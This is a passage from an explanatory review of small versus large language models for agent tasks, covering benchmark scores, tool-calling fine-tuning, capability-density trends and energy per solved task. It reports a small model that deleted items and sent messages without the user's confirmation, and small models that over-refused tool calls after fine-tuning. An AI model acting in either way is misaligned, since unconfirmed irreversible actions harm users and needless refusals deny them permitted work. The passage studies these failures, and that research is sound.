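Agostino and D'Souza's results include three exceptions to their claim that scores always rise with size within a family. Qwen3.5 2B solved 63% of tasks and the 4B version 58%, Qwen3 4B solved 73% and the 8B version 65%, and Gemma 3 12B scored a point higher than the 27B version. With 115 tasks, all three could be due to chance. Qwen3.5 scores still rose strongly overall, from 10% at 0.8B to 78% at 9B and 88% at 35B.

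The type of task mattered about as much as the choice of model. The average success rate was about 80% for file operations, 55% for web searches, 30% for scripting and 20% for delegating work to another agent. Retries added about 20 percentage points for web searches but only 3 for delegation. The poor delegation results fit the GAIA experiments, in which a small model did better as a helper than as the orchestrator.

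### Small models trained to call tools

Fine-tuning is central to Belcak and colleagues' argument, but AgentFloor leaves it out. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon make the most striking claim for it in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025). They trained OPT-350M, a model Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use thousands of web services. They report that it passed 77.6% of ToolBench's test questions, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 2.7% for Claude.

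This is weak evidence that a 350M model can replace a large one. The competing models date from 2023, and ChatGPT and Claude were not trained on ToolBench. ChatGPT also judged the results, using the written record of each attempt without requiring the calls to run. A model trained on thousands of such records could produce a convincing one even if its calls would have failed. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not generalise beyond ToolBench. In AgentFloor, the 270M FunctionGemma passed no runs at any level.

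In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models for the narrower job of choosing the right tools from a large catalogue. The model first splits a request into parts, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. For each part, a search program returns up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one.

The models first imitated examples written by Meta's 402B Llama 4 Maverick, then learned by reinforcement. The reward for splitting a request combines two measures:

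precision = matched parts / all parts

recall = (1/N) × Σ (1/rank)

N is the number of tools the request needs. A part is matched if the search finds a needed tool that no earlier part has found, and rank is that tool's position in the results. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three parts. One part finds a needed tool ranked first, another finds the other tool ranked fourth, and the last finds nothing. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625, and the reward is 0.65. Leaving out the last part would raise the reward to 0.77.

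The table gives the percentage of requests for which a model chose exactly the right tools. For Maverick, it gives the best result from several ways of prompting.

| Test | Maverick 402B | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 1.7B, trained | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (used in training) | 30.6 | 20.5 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| ToolBench G2 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| Gorilla | 16.0 | 8.0 | 21.2 | 29.9 |
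| CRAFT | 47.9 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| TaskBench | 80.6 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 72.8 |

On the first test, training mattered more than size, and the 1.7B model came within four points of the 8B one. Some of the skill also carried over to tools the models had never seen. But Maverick dates from April 2025 and was only prompted, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current large model would do, or how well Maverick would do with the same training. Maverick also did best on TaskBench, the only test that had both unfamiliar kinds of tools and requests needing several of them. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports a similar gain on another version of ToolBench, where training a 4B model to choose tools raised its score from 16.9% to 31.6%.

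Zhou and colleagues assume that no part of a request depends on the result of another, and their models never run the tools they choose. Their results therefore don't cover chains and branches, where AgentFloor found that small models were weakest.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, did train a model on dependent calls. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B in a simulated office with a calendar, email and contacts. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on new kinds with distracting tools. In an online shop it had not seen, the gain was smaller, from 74% to 83%. They did not compare the fine-tuned model with a large one.

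Fine-tuning can also make a small model worse at using tools. Public collections of tool-use examples include many in which the model declines to act. After training on these collections, the small model often refused to call tools, and its accuracy on one part of a standard tool-calling test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Removing the refusals from the training data brought accuracy back to 84.8%.

### Choosing a model before the task starts

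AgentFloor's scores suggest using small models for the easier tasks and a large model for the rest. Suppose a developer gives tasks without tools to Nemotron 4B, single calls and two-step chains to Ministral 3 8B, and everything else to GPT-5. With equal numbers of each kind of task, this system would pass about 60% of runs, the same as GPT-5 alone, while sending only half the tasks to GPT-5. The bill would fall by somewhat less than half, because the harder tasks usually use more tokens. The estimated pass rate is a little optimistic, since the small models were chosen by their scores on these same tasks.

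A real workload may consist mostly of simple tasks, such as single lookups, in which case a small model can do most of the work. But the share of calls it can handle may be much larger than the share of jobs it can complete. If a job takes nine routine calls and one difficult decision, a small model can make 90% of the calls and still be unable to finish the job alone. Belcak and colleagues make their claim about calls, while AgentFloor measures whole tasks carried out by one model. A score of zero on long planning is therefore compatible with their claim, as long as a large model does the planning.

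The developer also has to recognise the kind of task in advance. This is easy in a fixed workflow, where each call has a known purpose. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording 10,000 to 100,000 calls, removing personal data, grouping similar calls, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. It is harder when users can ask for anything. "Is the blue printer in stock?" needs one lookup, but if it isn't and the user wants a replacement by Friday, the conversation becomes a branching task. A system that started with the small model then needs a way to switch to a large one.

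The number of steps also doesn't show how much a mistake would matter. Cancelling an order takes one call, which puts it among the tasks that small models do best, but it may be impossible to undo. Before fine-tuning, Kovalenko and Redchych's 4B model deleted items or sent messages without the user's confirmation 94 times in one set of test tasks. Fine-tuning taught it to ask first, but much of this improvement disappeared when the tools were new. For calls like these, a harness that requires the user's approval is safer than relying on a model of any size to ask.

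## Newer small models against older large ones: Inkling-Small and the cost of a solved task

A small model is more likely to match a large one if it is newer. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from each parameter, so a model from 2026 can match one from 2024 that is many times its size. This helps people whose tasks stay the same more than those who always need the best model available, because large models improve too.

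### Inkling-Small and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released two open mixture-of-experts models in July 2026. The first, Inkling, has 975B parameters, 41B of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026). Inkling-Small followed two weeks later with 276B parameters, 12B of them active. The scores below come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

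| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs on a command line) | 64.7% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using many tools) | 54.4% | 45.5% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20.6% | 43.9% |

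Independent tests also show that the two models are about equal overall. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports 55% for both on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 and 41 on its general index. The developer's Terminal-Bench scores are higher, probably because of its harness. Raschka notes that Inkling's score came from an internal harness, which makes small differences from other models hard to interpret.

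Users can set how long either model reasons. Thinking Machines Lab tested both models at settings from "minimal" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench, which tests instruction following. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the smaller model was more efficient on all three and scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at every reasoning budget.

On τ³-Banking, Inkling-Small generated about 5,100 tokens per task and Inkling 8,400. At 2N operations per token, that takes 1.2 × 10^14 operations for Inkling-Small and 6.9 × 10^14 for Inkling. Dividing by the success rates gives 7.9 × 10^14 and 2.9 × 10^15 operations per solved task, respectively. Inkling-Small therefore used about a quarter as much compute per solved task, even though it solved a third fewer tasks. These figures leave out the computation needed to read the instructions and tool results, which can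 be considerable for an agent.

Inkling-Small also did well on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects. It took 34 turns on average, compared with 81 for Inkling, and was rated 917 to Inkling's 839. But the two models met almost the same share of the requirements (20% and 19%), so Artificial Analysis attributes much of the higher rating to better presentation.

### What the developer changed

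Thinking Machines Lab began training Inkling-Small after Inkling and used what it had learned to change the training data mix and recipe. It made a preview version using on-policy distillation, with Inkling as the teacher, then did two more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The company describes these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

Inkling-Small is therefore a poor example of doing without a large model, since it learned partly from one. Comparing it with Inkling also makes it look stronger than it was, because Inkling was not among the best large models of its time. GLM-5.2, the best open model with about as many active parameters as Inkling, has 40B active parameters and scored 51 on the same Artificial Analysis index. That was ten points more than Inkling, and Inkling-Small, which matched Inkling, was also far behind.

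The name "small" is also misleading, because Inkling-Small has almost 28 times as many parameters as the 10B limit used here for small models. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, or eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. A compressed version needs 180 GB. The model's low active parameter count makes it cheap to run for a company with many users, but it can't run on an ordinary laptop.

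Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) describes an even larger successor to Inkling-Small, with 594B parameters, 17B of them active. The company trained it with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks in several harnesses. For many of these tasks, a grading agent judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed the tests.

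Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* now lists the first model at 10. The first model had earlier scored 40, but the index has changed since July. On 69 programming tasks with a ten-hour limit, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25. GLM-5.2, an older model with more than twice as many active parameters, solved 42, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model available, solved 63.

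### Two years of text games

The text-game study by Cui and colleagues tested several generations of models in one harness. Qwen3.5 27B, from 2026, scored 46.5, while two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, scored 40.6 and 36.4. The Qwen model is a fifteenth the size of the Llama model, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Qwen's lead was largest in ALFWorld, at 18 points over GPT-4o and 43 over Llama.

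Models small enough for a laptop have also improved. Qwen3.5 9B scored 30.5, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B from 2024, which scored 30.7. Some of the gain probably comes from reasoning, since the newer model reasoned before each command and the older one didn't.

Newer models do not always score better. Three successive versions of Mistral Small scored 14.8, 8.8 and 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284B parameters and equals Inkling-Small on the Artificial Analysis index, scored only 14.7 in the text games. Developers may have improved these models mainly for other kinds of work, or the models may have worked poorly with the harness.

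### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure how fast models improve for their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. The estimate relies on two curves. The first, fitted to a series of reference models with 5M to 0.8B parameters, predicts loss on the test answers from model size and training data. The second, fitted to existing open models, predicts test score from loss. Working backwards through both curves converts a score into an effective parameter count. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 3B model that scores as well as a 6B reference model would after training on a trillion tokens has a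 density of 2.

Across 29 open models, the highest density followed

ln(density) = A × t + B,

with A about 0.007 per day. The doubling time is ln(2)/0.007, or about 99 days. By this "densing law", a model half the size can equal today's best open models in a little over three months. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a 2.4B model from February 2024 did about as well as Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier.

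The five tests behind the law cover exam questions, logic, mathematics and short programs, and none involves acting in an environment. The text games suggest slower progress. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, scored 32.0 on them, and about a year and a half later it still took a 9B model to come close. Under the law, a model of about 1.6B should match a 70B model from 18 months earlier, but Qwen3.5 2B scored only 5.1. One pair of models can't refute a trend, and the law describes models before they learn to follow instructions. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that the number of parameters an agent needs will halve every three months.

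The law also fails for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted this formula to 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

accuracy = b0 + b1 × log10(parameters) + b2 × months.

A tenfold increase in model size added about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the results for Inkling-Small, which matched Inkling on most reasoning and programming tests but scored far lower on factual knowledge.

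### Capability per unit of training

A developer can also raise density just by training on more text. Liquid AI's 2.6B model took almost as much computation to train as the 70B Chinchilla, so its small size reflects training on more text as well as better methods. Algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, measures the methods more directly.

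To estimate it, researchers need a common scale for models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2 and the model is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores 73%. Fitting all the scores at once places every model and benchmark on the same scale.

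Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If training uses 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², of compute. Cutting compute to a sixth therefore makes the model about 2.4 times smaller (the square root of 6), not six times.

The 38 benchmarks include both exams and agent tasks, such as repairing software. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's 50% time horizons and found that the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which by their fitted formula multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. At least among leading models, then, those with higher general capability have tended to complete longer tasks. The link may be weaker for a small model with narrow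 training, such as VibeThinker-3B.

Anthropic attributes even more of its own progress to better methods. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic has said this includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

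Low training compute doesn't show that these models are small. By the 6ND rule, 10^26 operations could train a model with 100B active parameters on 167 trillion tokens or one with 500B on 33 trillion, and Anthropic does not disclose which is closer. The loss curve describes how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains, so it doesn't measure multi-step ability either.

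### Large models improve too

Developers of large models can use most of these improvements too, and some may help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods whose benefit grows with training compute. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves a tenth of the compute at a small scale but three quarters at a large one. A small model can therefore overtake last year's large model without the gap between small and large models narrowing.

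The table compares the scores of the best model with up to 10B parameters and the best model of any size in Cui and colleagues' study, first among models from 2024 and then among those from 2026.

| Games | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Gap in 2024 | Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 13.9 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 64.2 | 33.7 |
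| The 68 outside Jericho | 23 | 83 | 60 | 52 | 97 | 45 |
| Jericho | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 22.8 | 19.3 |

Overall, the gap hardly changed. It shrank in the simpler games, where the best model scores so close to 100 that it has little room to improve. In Jericho, the long games written for people, the gap more than doubled, although part of the increase may come from large models having memorized more walkthroughs. The gap seems to narrow on tasks that large models have nearly mastered and widen on tasks that are still hard for all models.

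How much this matters depends on the user. A company that wants an agent to process refunds can switch to a small model as soon as one handles refunds well enough, because the company gains nothing from a large model's lead on harder tasks.

People often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between small and large ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the open-closed gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index that is comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. At release it had been 64 days behind, about the same as the 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Open models improved greatly in those two years without clearly reducing their lag.

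This comparison is between open and closed models, so it provides almost no evidence about size. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, has 1.1 trillion. The sizes of the closed models are undisclosed. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag for models that fit on one gaming graphics card is more relevant to small models, but it covers general tests and dates from August 2025.

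A constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in the length of tasks that models can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones on long tasks. The time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When closed models manage 12-hour tasks, open ones manage about 7-hour tasks. If the lag stays the same, open models will manage about 14 hours when closed ones reach 24, and the difference will have grown from 5 hours to 10. Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months, in which case the lag would shrink.

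### Energy per solved task

Whatever year a small model comes from, its low cost per step saves money or energy only if it finishes enough tasks. Siraj and Barbati applied the formula for cost per solved task to energy in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, an October 2026 study of how to choose a model for an agent. If each step takes energy e, a task has L steps and one error ruins the attempt, then

energy per solved task = e × L / p^L,

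where p is the step accuracy.

In one example, a small model gets 95% of steps right, while a larger one gets 99% right but uses ten times as much energy per step. On a 20-step task, the small model needs about 2.8 attempts per success and the larger one about 1.2, so the small model's energy advantage falls from tenfold to about fourfold. On a 56-step task, the two models use about the same energy per success.

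Limiting retries doesn't change this. If each attempt succeeds with probability S and the agent can try up to K times, it makes (1 − (1 − S)^K)/S attempts on average and solves the task with probability 1 − (1 − S)^K. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/S attempts per solved task, whatever K is. A higher limit lets the agent solve more tasks, but the average cost per solved task stays the same.

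Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open models with 0.6B to 27B parameters. Every model ran on the same 16 GB graphics card, so the 27B model must have been heavily compressed. They measured the card's power 20 times a second, leaving out the rest of the computer. None of the models had training for the two tasks, and each attempted 15 examples of both:

- In the order task, the model keeps a running total as items are added to or removed from an order.
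- In the tools task, it makes one change to a customer's orders at each step. Requests such as "add two mugs to that same order" require it to remember earlier changes, because the tools reply only "ok".

The table gives the step accuracy and the energy per solved task for five of the models. A kilojoule (kJ) runs a 10-watt lamp for 100 seconds.

| Model | Order task: step accuracy | 20 steps | 50 steps | Tools task: step accuracy | 20 steps | 50 steps |
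|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.0% | 0.5 kJ | 2.4 kJ | 91.5% | 1.5 kJ | none solved |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 0.4 kJ | 1.8 kJ | 93.0% | 3.7 kJ | none solved |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 1.3 kJ | 4.0 kJ | 94.8% | 3.0 kJ | 48.4 kJ |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 2.1 kJ | 6.4 kJ | 97.0% | 1.8 kJ | 12.2 kJ |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 4.2 kJ | 11.0 kJ | 98.8% | 4.2 kJ | 12.2 kJ |

In the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used the least energy per solved task from 3 steps to about 100, and Qwen3 8B used the least beyond that. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kJ per solved task, almost four times as much as the 8B model, because it failed so often. The 27B model was not the most efficient at any length up to 150 steps. In the harder tools task, larger models became the most efficient at far fewer steps, and the 27B model used the least energy beyond about 50 to 60 steps. Only six of the 15 models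 completed any tools task of 50 steps.

Newer models were sometimes better for their size. In the tools task, Ministral 3 3B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 8B and used about a third less energy per step. But the older Llama 3.1 8B also used less energy per step than Qwen3 8B, though the saving was much smaller.

The formula predicted the crossover lengths fairly well. For 72 of the 88 crossovers that Siraj and Barbati observed, the prediction fell within the 95% range of the measurement. But they made the predictions from the same runs, so this shows the formula describes these models, not that it would work for new ones. Small models also lost some of their advantage as the record grew. Over 150 steps, energy per step rose up to fourfold for the smallest models and by a quarter or less for the largest.

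The model that uses less energy is not always the faster one. On the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used less energy than Qwen3 8B up to 94 steps, but Qwen3 8B took less time per solved task beyond 83 steps. The experiment did not measure monetary cost. In an invented example of a 40-step customer-service task, Siraj and Barbati compare a model that costs 34 cents and takes 203 seconds per solved task with a more reliable one that costs 72 cents and takes 126 seconds. The choice between them depends on whether the customer is waiting.

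### When there is only one attempt

All these savings depend on a failed attempt doing no harm and on someone or something noticing the failure. An early check helps the small model because the harness can stop a failed attempt before it uses energy on the remaining steps, so the crossover comes later.

Cost per solved task is the wrong measure when an agent can't try again. If it must have at least a 90% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, the longest task a model can take on is its 90% horizon. In the order task, that is about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for Qwen3.8 27B. From about 112 steps, the 27B model is the only one of the 15 that qualifies, although it is never the most efficient when models can retry freely. In the tools task, no model qualifies beyond about 9 steps. Siraj and Barbati conclude that a task for which no model qualifies has to change, for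 example by having a person confirm each step that can't be undone.
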